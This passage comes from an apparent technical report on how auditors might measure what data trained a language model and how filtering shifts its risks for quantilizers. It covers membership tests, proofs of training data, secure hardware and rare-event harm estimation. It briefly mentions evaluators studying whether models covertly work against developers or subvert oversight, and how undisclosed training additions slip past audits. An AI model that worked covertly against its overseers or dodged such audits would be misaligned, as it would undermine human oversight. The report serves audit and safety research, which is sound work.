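
### Testing one document at a time

Membership inference tries to detect a document in the training data even if the model can't recite it. Models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better than new text of the same kind, so the simplest version counts an unusually predictable document as a probable member of the training data. A refinement called Zlib adjusts for how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, since repetitive text is easy to predict anyway. These tests need the probabilities the model gives a text, which closed services often don't provide.

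Researchers usually report a test's AUC, the chance that a random document from the training data gets a higher score than a random document from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Early membership tests looked good partly because of bad control groups. A widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and those from after 2023 as controls, but the two groups also differ in vocabulary and in the events they describe. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Das and colleagues exposed the problem with a classifier that only counted words, without using a language model. It identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, which was better than any published membership test on that benchmark. The tests could therefore have been detecting an article's age rather than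 whether the model had trained on it.

Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison using the open Pythia models, whose developers shuffled the training text and saved copies of each model during training. For any saved copy, the text it had already trained on differs only by chance from the text it had not yet reached. On models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the six published tests did significantly better than guessing at telling the two apart.

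Membership tests struggle here for good reasons. A large model may train on a document only once, among many millions of others. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also points out that membership is blurred on the web. A document outside the training data may share long passages with one inside it, and a lightly rewritten training document may no longer match the original.

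Hayes and colleagues tested whether the tests were weak or the evidence was absent. They used one of the strongest known methods, training more than 4,000 reference models on random halves of a dataset. For each document, the method compares the reference models that trained on it with those that didn't, and checks which group the target model resembles. For target models with 10 million to a billion parameters, trained on the usual amount of data in a single pass, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. The evidence exists but is faint, and an outsider can't afford to collect it this way from a commercial model.

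Repetition makes training data easier to detect. Training one model on the same data ten times raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.80. A licensed archive that a developer repeats ten times should therefore be easier to detect than ordinary web pages, which is useful because heavy repetition also raises L.

In the broadest comparison so far, *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They matched the controls to the training documents in vocabulary, length and, where possible, date and quality. The best tests averaged an AUC of 0.68, and the simple Zlib test, one of the oldest, was among them. Purpose-built sets of mathematics problems were much easier to detect than web pages, even when the web pages appeared more often in training. Using unmatched controls raised some AUCs and lowered others, by as much as 0.42, so there is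 no simple correction for a bad control group.

*AttenMIA* (2026) reports that a test based on a model's internal attention patterns does much better than tests based on its outputs. The test requires the model's weights, which an operator of an open-weight model has. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues included it in their matched comparisons, so it is not yet known how much of its advantage would remain under those conditions.

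### A thousand documents from a blocked site

An auditor rarely cares about a single document. Suppose a website refuses all AI crawlers, and its owner tests 1,000 of its articles on a model to find out what share of them the developer used. The test correctly flags a fraction *t* of the articles that were in the training data and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest. If a fraction *p* of all the articles test positive, the estimated share used is

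s = (p − f)/(t − f)

The table shows how many positives to expect. Its first row uses Wang and colleagues' best result on the largest Pythia model they tested; the other two rows are invented.

| Test | t | f | Positives if none were used | If half were used | If all were used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best test on Pythia | 1.6% | 1% | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| A much better test | 30% | 1% | 10 | 155 | 300 |
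| The same test on a site with predictable articles | 30% | 5% | 50 | 175 | 300 |

If the Pythia test gives 13 positives, the formula estimates that the developer used half of the articles. But 13 positives are practically no evidence of how many it used, because chance would often produce a count between 4 and 16 if the developer had used none of them, and between 8 and 24 if it had used them all.

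The better test would measure the share to within about 8 percentage points if the owner has the right false-positive rate for this site. If the owner believes the rate is 1% when it's really 5%, the test would return 50 positives for a developer that used no articles, and the owner would conclude that the developer had used about 14% of the site.

To measure the false-positive rate, the owner needs similar articles that can't have been in the training data. Unpublished drafts from the same years would be best, because newer articles would bring back the problem of dates. A publisher may have many such drafts, but a quantilizer's operator who wants to check a hundred publishers doesn't have access to them.

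Luo and colleagues describe a similar method, Dataset Usage Cardinality Inference. It corrects individual predictions for the test's bias and adds them up to estimate how much of a known dataset a developer used. Like the formula above, it gives the share of documents used, not a selection weight. If a developer used half of a site's articles ten times each, the site would have five times the weight it would get if every article were used once. A document can also test positive because the developer used a copy from another site.

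### What the weights add

*WARP* (2026) estimates a model's training mixture from the geometry of its weights and the footprints that known datasets leave in them. Its average error was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2 Small, both tiny by current standards. That is about a third better than the strongest alternative tested, but if a category makes up 5% of the training data, an error of 10 points is twice its true share.

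*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's weights before and after further training, then searches a large public corpus for documents that would push the weights in the same direction. In one test, a model trained on the selected documents classified news stories with 80% accuracy, compared with 88% for the original training data and 65% for random documents.

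The documents found this way were useful substitutes, but may not have been among those the developer used. The method also needs the weights from before and after training. An operator could apply it to the step from a published base model to its instruction-following version. Pretraining starts from random weights that developers seldom publish, so an operator usually can't make the same comparison for the base model.

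### Why a filter is harder to detect than a source

All these methods test for something the tester can describe in advance, such as a language, a corpus or a particular document. A filter's rule isn't part of the training text, and the pages it rejected never reached the model, so a tester can at most notice that something is scarcer than expected. If the share of forum posts in a model's output is half that in the reference, the forums may have opted out, a filter may have removed half of their posts, or the developer may have added a lot of other text.

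Many filters don't change the broad proportions of the mixture. Suppose a developer switches from a filter that keeps half of the web pages to one that keeps a tenth, and crawls five times as many pages to make up the difference. Web text still makes up 77% of the mixture, so a perfect estimate of the mixture would be the same before and after, even though L within the web text has risen from 2 to 10.

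Shi and colleagues tested this problem on a small scale, using web pages that had scored just above the quality cut-off for OLMo 2's training data and others that had scored just below it and been rejected. The more effective tests averaged an AUC of 0.62 on these pages, even though each accepted page appeared about nine times in the training data. A tester looking at a single page would have little idea whether it had been accepted.

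The average over many pages is more informative. With 150 pages on each side, as in this experiment, a difference of that size would seldom arise by chance. An auditor who suspected that an open-weight developer had used a particular public filter could score a few hundred pages with it, match pages on either side of the suspected cut-off and check whether the model predicts the accepted ones better. The result could support or weaken a claim about a specific filter, but it wouldn't help to discover an unknown one. Auditors also can't run this test with a closed developer's own classifier, because nobody outside the company has it.

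### Further training and rewritten text

Mansour and Heckel couldn't get random passages from models trained to follow instructions, because a single starting token produced a greeting and an offer of help. Luo and colleagues warn that their method assumes the output still reflects the pretraining mixture, and that extensive further training can make this assumption false. A tokenizer doesn't have this problem, since its merges are fixed before pretraining begins.

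Further training can also make a model resemble another company's. Mansour and Heckel gave seven popular chat models the same prompts and trained a classifier on pairs of them. It told most pairs apart well but was wrong 48.7% of the time for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, almost the same as guessing. A much larger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time. Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek may have trained its model on GPT-4o's answers to those prompts. To test whether this could explain the result, they trained a Qwen model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers, and the larger classifier's accuracy in telling it apart from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. The similarity is still only a hint that DeepSeek did this, because the developers could have used similar data for other reasons.

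Rewriting has a similar effect on pretraining text. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote passages from C4 and FineWeb sentence by sentence, a classifier could tell the two corpora apart 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it rewrote them more freely and dropped unnecessary formatting, accuracy fell to 66%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose that they train on text from other models, so part of what these methods detect in a commercial model may be the style of an earlier one.

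Suppose a developer licenses a newspaper archive, has a model rewrite each article five different ways and trains only on the rewrites. The archive's advice then gets five times its normal weight. A search for the newspaper's sentences would probably find nothing, a membership test on the original articles would have little to detect, and a corpus classifier might attribute the text to the model that rewrote it.

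## What inspection and proof could establish with the developer's help

A developer can answer many of the questions that tests on a finished model leave open, because it has the training data and the records of the training run. An auditor who won't take the developer's word needs to check whether the model was trained on the data the developer shows, and how the developer chose that data. Most research so far addresses the first question.

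### Proving which data produced a model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a procedure, called a proof of training data, for verifying what data a model was trained on. The developer gives the auditor the data in the order the model saw it, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the auditor checks the original run in pieces.

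The strongest check is to repeat a segment of the training run. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the text listed for that segment and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Because of hardware noise, even two runs on the same text never match exactly, so the auditor allows a margin of error.

Retraining every segment would take too much compute, so Choi and colleagues add a test that needs less. They found that a model's advantage in predicting its training text over unseen text is greatest just after it trains on that text and then fades. The auditor takes 1% of the text listed for a segment and measures how well the checkpoints before and after that segment predict it. If the developer made up the checkpoints, the later one won't predict the text much better than the earlier one.

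The developer must also compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of the whole dataset and use it to generate the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character of the dataset changes both. A developer that trained on one dataset therefore has no known efficient way to invent another that would have led to the same checkpoints.

The less compute-intensive tests use about 1.3% of the computing power of the original training run, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues tried them on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on Pythia models with up to a billion, all much smaller than commercial models. The memorization effect grew stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but it seemed to weaken near the end of training.

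A dishonest developer's best option is probably to train on extra text without reporting it. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more text to one of 18 segments. Retraining the segment detected the addition, but the memorization test didn't, because an auditor can't test for text they don't know about. If a developer adds text to nine of the 18 segments, an auditor who retrains three at random has a 90% chance of catching it. If the developer adds text to only one, the chance is 17%. A large addition also changes the weights by an unusually large amount, so the auditor can see where to look, but a modest addition to a few segments can go undetected. Small direct changes to the weights and misreported settings might also go undetected.

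That gap matters a lot for a quantilizer. Suppose a harmful plan appears in 1,000 of a billion documents. Adding 9,000 more such documents would make the plan ten times as common while enlarging the corpus by less than a thousandth of a per cent. So L could be 10 even for a model whose record passed every test.

It's also hard to prove that a developer left particular data out of training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as an open challenge for licensed data, and a site owner who opted out of crawling wants the same kind of proof.

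### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

The auditor in this scheme sees the developer's data, code and weights, which few developers would agree to. Researchers have since tried to reduce how much the auditor has to see.

One approach uses a trusted execution environment, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) defines as a processor feature that shields a program from everything else on the same computer. The hardware can also sign a statement about the software it loaded, called an attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this now covers both the main processor and the graphics chips that do most of the computation. Running a finished model this way adds little overhead, under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters according to the *Crypto x AI* survey.

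Training is harder. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that training large models entirely inside secure environments is impractical because most widely available ones are on main processors. It proposes letting ordinary graphics chips do the heavy calculation while the secure processor repeats randomly chosen parts. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) has a similar scheme, in which the provider records hashes of intermediate states and a secure processor later recomputes a sample. The scheme covers fine-tuning, so it wouldn't verify a base model's pretraining.

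A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing it. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses such proofs to tie a model to a signed, authorized dataset without proving every training step. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer skips the training history, commits to a model's weights and then proves how well that model predicts a set of test sequences. Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only the benchmarked operations.

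Such a proof could help a quantilizer's operator, even though it can't show what the model was trained on. How well a model predicts a text depends on the probability it gives that text, so an operator could use it to check whether a closed base model gives a particular harmful plan more probability than it should. But the same plan can be worded in countless ways, and each proof covers only the wordings tested.

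### A proven dataset is still a selected one

Even a perfect proof that a model was trained on dataset D would not show what the developer filtered out to produce D. Suppose D contains 2,000 documents that recommend an illegal tax scheme and 8,000 that warn against it. Those may be all the documents on the scheme that the developer ever collected. Or it may have collected 80,000 warnings and used a quality filter that dropped 72,000 of them for reading like forum complaints, raising the share of recommendations from 2.4% to 20%.

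Proof of training data can establish only how often a document enters training, which isn't enough to work out that document's selection weight. To learn what D was chosen from, an auditor needs records that none of the proofs above require.

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| Crawl log, with dates and refusals | Which pages opt-outs removed before any filtering |
| Rejected documents, or a random sample of them | The share kept in each category |
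| Filter code and cut-offs | Whether the filter would keep a given document |
| Mixture weights and repetition counts | How often the model saw each document that was kept |
| Originals of rewritten documents | Whose text the synthetic data came from |

The developer should commit to these records before it knows which documents the auditor will ask about. It could hash every candidate document together with the decision to keep or drop it, combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, and publish the single fingerprint that results. The tree would let it later reveal one document and prove that it was on the list. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of ten billion documents take up 320 gigabytes, which a company of this size can easily store.

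*PAL\*M* (2026) partly achieves this by using secure hardware to attest operations on a dataset and the training that follows. In principle, the same technique could prove that a particular filter produced D from a committed pool of candidates, but the auditor would still have to judge whether the filter was good.

A developer could also leave documents off the list. For text from Common Crawl, an auditor can pick pages from the public archive and check whether the list includes them. For a private crawl, the auditor would need help from site owners, whose server logs record the crawler's visits.

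### What a sample of 10,000 documents can show

An auditor can estimate the filter's retention rate from a sample, without reading the whole pool. Suppose they draw 10,000 candidate documents at random, each marked as kept or dropped, and check that the ones marked "kept" are in D. If the filter kept 1,000 of the 10,000, its retention rate is about 10%. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of 9.4% to 10.6%.

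A category's selection weight, relative to the average, is its retention rate divided by the overall retention rate. The table uses invented counts and ignores repetition.

| Category | Candidates | Kept | Relative weight | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 500 | 150 | 3 | 2.6–3.4 |
| Forum posts | 2,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Tax advice | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.25–5.6 |
| Everything else | 7,490 | 748 | 1 | 0.9–1.1 |

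The sample measures the weights of news and forum posts well. It's nearly useless for tax advice, because it's consistent with the filter having cut that text to a quarter of its normal share or multiplied it by more than five. The auditor would have to draw a million documents at random to get 1,000 on tax advice. Searching the whole pool for tax advice and sampling from the results would take much less work. If the filter kept 200 of 1,000 documents sampled this way, the estimated retention rate would be 20%, give or take 2.5 points. The search might miss badly written or unusual documents, though, and the filter may treat those differently.

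If a type of document makes up only one in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 would contain no examples about 90% of the time. But the filter can't have multiplied the share of such documents by more than 1/α, which here is at most about 10.6. To turn this into a limit on L, the auditor also needs the repetition counts. If the developer repeats some documents five times and uses the average kept document 1.2 times, L could be as high as 5/(0.1 × 1.2), or about 42.

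The same sample can help determine the sign of the covariance between weight and cost. Suppose reviewers judge that 100 of the 10,000 documents recommend something harmful. If harmfulness doesn't affect what the filter keeps, about ten of them should be among the 1,000 it kept. If only three are, that's fairly good evidence that the filter made the base safer, since three or fewer would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. This works for common harms that reviewers can recognize, but not for a rare catastrophe or one that nobody thought to look for.

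### Who can inspect the data now

No operator of a quantilizer has this kind of access today, but the European Commission and a few evaluators have some of it.

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office now enforces general-purpose model providers' duties to document relevant information, adopt copyright policies and publish summaries of their training content. The documentation is more promising than the public summary because, under Annex XI of the AI Act, it must describe where the training data came from and how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it. The Commission can demand this documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, which could conceivably include a sample of rejected documents. It can also evaluate a model directly.

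So the Commission's powers cover pretraining data, but it must keep what it learns confidential, and it hasn't published an assessment of any developer's filters. The Act also exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. Operators can often download the weights of these exempt models, so the Commission may know least about the bases that are easiest to quantilize.

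Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside the companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes an earlier pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that such evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

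OpenAI followed in November, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists their subjects as described by the assessors themselves and by OpenAI, in passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Evaluator | Subject | Pretraining data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from building the company's models | Possibly covered by "training pipelines"; not mentioned by name |
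| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers | "Relevant training data", not defined |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Not mentioned |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals; monitoring training runs | Not mentioned |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests applied after pretraining | Outside the stated subject |

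None of these descriptions mentions how either company selects its pretraining text. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closest. It describes how six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to study whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight. They might look at pretraining documents for this, but they would have little reason to measure how many tax pages a filter dropped.

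The evaluators' access is also limited in other ways. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot with access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Talking to staff could matter as much to an audit of filters as reading the code, because a cut-off that looks arbitrary may have a reason that nobody wrote down.

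Someone who already works in a developer's offices could do the 10,000-document exercise in a few weeks and publish only the table of weights. This would go only slightly beyond what these companies already allow.

### Secrets, personal data and lawsuits

A developer might not let the evaluator publish even that table, and METR's first results from inside Anthropic aren't very encouraging. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It described the redactions as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also gives training information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. A filter's code and exact cut-off would surely qualify, and retention rates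 for 20 broad categories might.

An operator might then get only METR's opinion that a filter made the base safer, with a note that the supporting evidence is secret. That opinion would have some value, but how much depends on METR's independence. Gyges argues that METR has close social ties to Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Under the current terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it decides which material falls into the categories it may redact.

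Cryptography can ease some concerns about secrecy. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose only hashes at first, then supply the full data and weights on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. The auditor would leave with the results but no copy of the corpus.

Filters often exist to remove personal data, so keeping rejected documents for an auditor means keeping the addresses and medical details that the filter was supposed to delete. The auditor could instead sample the rejected documents soon after the filter runs, classify them on the developer's computers and then delete the text. But the auditor would have to be on site at the right time, and nobody could recheck the classification afterwards.

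The fear of lawsuits may be the biggest obstacle. A crawl log that shows visits to forbidden pages would be excellent evidence for a publisher, and a court could order the developer to hand it over. The newspapers suing OpenAI are already fighting over tools that could search its training data. A developer that never logged rejected pages has much less to disclose, so keeping no log is the safest policy legally, but it leaves an auditor with the least evidence. Legal protection for audit records would remove the incentive not to keep them, but it would hurt publishers whose rights the developer may have violated. Protecting only the category totals seems a better compromise, since an operator can use them to estimate selection weights and a publisher could hardly prove a claim with them.

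## How far the selection can be bounded without seeing it

If the model's weights are open, an operator without the developer's records can still compute the probability of any text the model might produce. But these probabilities aren't enough to recover the selection, because a selection weight compares training text with the reference distribution, and the model gives the operator at most one of the two.

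### Two references that fit one model

Suppose someone asks a base model how to invest their savings. It recommends an index fund 60% of the time, a single company's shares 30% and a ruinous scheme 10%. The table shows two reference distributions that are consistent with these answers if the model copies its training text.

| Advice | Base | Reference 1 | Weight under reference 1 | Reference 2 | Weight under reference 2 |
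| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index fund | 60% | 60% | 1 | 79% | 0.76 |
| Single company | 30% | 30% | 1 | 20% | 1.5 |
| Ruinous scheme | 10% | 10% | 1 | 1% | 10 |

Under reference 1, people recommend the scheme one time in ten, and selection changed nothing. Under reference 2, selection made the scheme ten times as common, so L is 10. Both explanations reproduce the model exactly. Any other reference that gives all three answers some probability can also do this, because dividing the base's probabilities by the reference's always produces weights that fit.

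A million more samples would measure the 60%, 30% and 10% more precisely without favouring either reference. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes identification problems like this one from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. Only better data or further assumptions can reduce an identification problem.

An operator could get better data simply by asking 300 careful people for investment advice. About 30 of them would recommend the scheme under reference 1, and about three under reference 2. But a survey of that size couldn't distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000. An operator who could afford a large enough survey might as well quantilize over the people's answers instead of the model's.

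### What the missing share reveals

An operator who can't identify the reference exactly may still be able to narrow it down. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified if the observed data are compatible with more than one value. The aim is then to find the range of compatible values.

Manski's simplest range is for missing data. Suppose the operator knows that 30% of the reference's texts on tax never reached the model, and that 5% of the tax texts that reached it recommend an illegal scheme. If none of the missing texts recommends the scheme, the share of all the reference's tax texts that recommend it is 70% of 5%, or 3.5%. If all of the missing texts recommend it, the share is 33.5%. The range is always as wide as the missing share, here 30 percentage points, and it requires no assumption about why the texts are missing.

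The lower end is the dangerous one for a quantilizer, because there the selection raised the scheme's share from 3.5% in the reference to 5%. That is a factor of 1.43, the L that the earlier formula gives for removing 30% of the text. At the upper end, the selection removed mostly bad advice and left the scheme less than a sixth as common as in the reference.

If a filter keeps only a tenth of the text, the same calculation gives a range from 0.5% to 90.5%, which is almost useless. The statistician Cochran considered worst-case ranges for surveys with missing answers in the 1950s, but abandoned them because they were often too conservative.

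Researchers more often assume that data are missing at random, meaning that the missing texts resemble the ones they have. That assumption gives a single answer, 5%. Manski considers it rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments. It suits the web poorly because accurate news outlets refuse crawlers far more often than inaccurate ones do. Under what Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions give more informative conclusions, but people have less reason to believe them.

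Comparing developers can narrow the range without such a strong assumption. Suppose a second developer collected from the same reference but lost only 10% of the tax texts, and the illegal scheme appears in 2% of the rest. The scheme's share of the reference would then be between 1.8% and 11.8%. The range from the first developer's data is 3.5% to 33.5%, so the true share must lie between 3.5% and 11.8%. Since the scheme is less common than that in the second developer's text, an operator would know that this developer's selection had helped. But the method requires knowing what share of the tax texts each developer lost, which closed developers don't publish.

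### Assuming a limit on the selection

If the operator doesn't know the missing share, they can assume a limit on how strongly the selection favoured any text and see how the conclusion changes with that limit. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, did this with the test scores of students from the Aymara, an ethnic minority in northern Chile. The 847 who took a national mathematics test averaged 502 points, but other Aymara students hadn't taken it. If the students most likely to take the test were at most nine times as likely to do so as the least likely, the average for the whole group would have been between 410 and 591.

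Assuming a symmetric distribution of scores narrowed the range to 426–578. An operator can seldom justify such an assumption, because a plan either causes a disaster or doesn't, and outcomes of that kind don't follow a bell curve.

*Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) uses a limit closer to L. In the simpler of its two models, nobody's chance of entering the sample is more than Γ times the average or less than 1/Γ of it. The upper limit amounts to assuming that L is at most Γ. The lower limit fails for any filter that always rejects some documents, since their chance is zero. This failure doesn't affect the cost bound, which depends only on L.

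Their main model separates what the analyst can observe from what they can't. In one survey about vaccines, people without a college education were under-represented by at least 20 percentage points. An analyst can correct for this by giving their answers more weight. People who distrust health authorities were probably under-represented too, but nobody recorded that, so Γ has to cover it. Similarly, anyone can look up which outlets refuse crawlers, but the developer's filter is hidden.

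### From a factor of 10 to 137

Suppose half of the reference text on a topic comes from news outlets with high factual ratings and half from outlets with low ones. Suppose also that the outlets are all the same size, that they refuse a crawler at the rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for GPTBot (55.4% of high-rated outlets and 3.7% of low-rated ones), and that the developer complies. Of every 100 articles, about 22 from high-rated outlets and 48 from low-rated outlets remain. The low-rated outlets' share rises from 50% to about 68%, a factor of 1.37.

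The developer then applies an undisclosed filter that keeps 10% of the remaining text. In the worst case, the filter keeps every article that recommends some ruinous plan, and all of them come from inaccurate outlets. The table follows such a plan from a reference share of one in 10,000 to the output of a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

| Stage | Probability of the ruinous plan | Increase over the reference |
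| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.01% | 1 |
| After opt-outs | 0.0137% | 1.37 |
| After the filter | 0.137% | 13.7 |
| After quantilizing | 1.37% | 137 |

Without any selection, the quantilizer would have chosen the plan at most 0.1% of the time, ten times its rate in the reference. Almost all of the rise in that multiple from 10 to 137 comes from the filter, the step the operator knows least about. The result also depends on several other assumptions, which better evidence could replace.

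| Assumption | What happens if it's wrong | Evidence that could replace it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outlets are equal in size | The factor of 1.37 rises or falls | Word counts by domain in a public corpus |
| The developer obeyed refusals and didn't fill the gaps with old copies or licensed text | The factor of 1.37 may disappear | Crawl logs, dates and lists of licensed sources |
| Only inaccurate outlets recommend the plan | If only accurate ones do, opt-outs cut its share to 0.63 times the original | Reviewers' judgments of articles from both groups |
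| The filter kept 10% of the text | A stricter filter allows a larger factor | The developer's retention rate |
| The filter kept every article that recommends the plan | If it ignores the plan, the factor of 10 becomes 1 | A sample of rejected documents |
| The developer used each article once | Repetition can raise the total | Repetition counts |
| The model copies its training proportions | The total has no fixed limit | Tests of the model's output |

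The even split between outlets isn't in the table because it is the operator's choice of reference. An operator who trusts only accurate outlets would give the others no weight in the reference. L would then be infinite if the base could produce anything that only the inaccurate outlets publish.

The operator can also work backwards to find how much selection they could tolerate. Suppose the plan's rate in the reference is one in 100,000, and the operator will accept one in 1,000 from a quantilizer with q = 0.1. L can then be as high as 10. Opt-outs account for a factor of 1.37, which leaves a factor of 7.3 for the filter, so the filter must have kept at least 13.7% of the text. The looser FineWeb-Edu filter, which kept 36%, would pass, while the stricter one and DCLM's would fail. A developer could settle this question by publishing the percentage of text its filter kept.

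### What the remedies cost

The table compares five ways to reduce the risk, using the same example.

| Remedy | Effect on the factor of 137 | Cost | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a base with a published corpus | Replaces the worst case for the filter with a count | Perhaps a weaker model | The model copies the corpus's proportions |
| Raise q from 0.1 to 0.5 | Reduces it to 27 | Less useful plans | The limit on L is correct |
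| Reweight for known opt-outs | Reduces it to 100 | Retraining, or discarding some outputs | Outlets that refuse crawlers write like similar ones that don't |
| Measure the base's harmful outputs | Makes it unnecessary for the harms measured | Many samples and a reliable judge | Someone can name and recognize the harm |
| Sample only where several models agree | Replaces it with 40 times the average risk of the safest models, at four attempts per answer | Several models, and some prompts without an answer | Enough of the models are safe |

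A published corpus addresses the largest uncertainty. With a model such as Apertus, the operator could find the documents on their topic and check whether the filter favoured the ruinous plan. If the filter had no effect on how common the plan was, the factor would fall from 137 to 13.7. The operator would still have to judge how the text the developers collected compares with the reference.

Raising q can't fully compensate for the selection, because even at q = 1 the plan could be 13.7 times as likely as in the reference. To offset only the opt-outs, the operator would need to raise q from 0.1 to 0.137, which in Jermyn's version means choosing the best of about seven samples instead of ten.

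Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers use the pattern of refusals to adjust how often they sample from each kind of site. In the example, each surviving article would count about 2.2 times if it came from an accurate outlet and about 1.04 times if it came from an inaccurate one. An operator who can't retrain the model could get the same balance by discarding just over half of the outputs that resemble articles from inaccurate outlets, if a classifier could recognize those outputs.

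Like licensing, reweighting restores the volume of accurate news but not the missing outlets. If every outlet covering a subject refused, there is nothing left to reweight.

### Measuring the base's own harm rate

One could object that the operator doesn't need to know the selection. The 1/q limit applies to the base's own cost, whatever the reference was, so an operator who measured how often the base produces harmful plans could divide that rate by q and ignore L.

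The objection holds in the example above but fails for rarer plans. In the example, the ruinous plan makes up 0.137% of the base's output, so 10,000 samples would contain about 14 cases, and a competent reviewer would notice them. If the plan's rate in the reference were one in ten million instead, the quantilizer could choose it once in 73,000 answers, yet 10,000 samples from the base would almost certainly contain none. If 10,000 samples contain no ruinous plan, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the base's rate is below about 0.03%, which allows a rate of 0.3% after quantilizing with q = 0.1. To show with the same confidence that the quantilizer's rate is below one in a million, the operator would need about 30 million clean samples for a single prompt.

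In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that small samples can be very misleading. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

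They also developed a method that needs less compute. It steers the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and then reduces the weight of each harmful answer according to how much less likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by adjusting the model's weights. They tested events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events on the smaller model, the estimates could typically be wrong by a factor of about 16, which is accurate enough for many decisions. At that error, the true probability of an event estimated at one in a billion might be one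 in 60 million. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and take more of their samples from openings that seem likely to lead to the event.

These methods make rare events easier to estimate, but they all estimate the probability of an event that someone has specified, and the estimate depends heavily on the prompt. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would respond harmfully to one question about demeaning people for their gender about five times in a trillion. When they reworded the question, the estimate rose to 1.5 in 1,000. Measurements on a sample of reworded requests predicted the worst risk among the remaining ones. An operator can therefore partly overcome this problem if future prompts resemble the tested ones, but can't rely on this for an agent that keeps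 meeting new situations.

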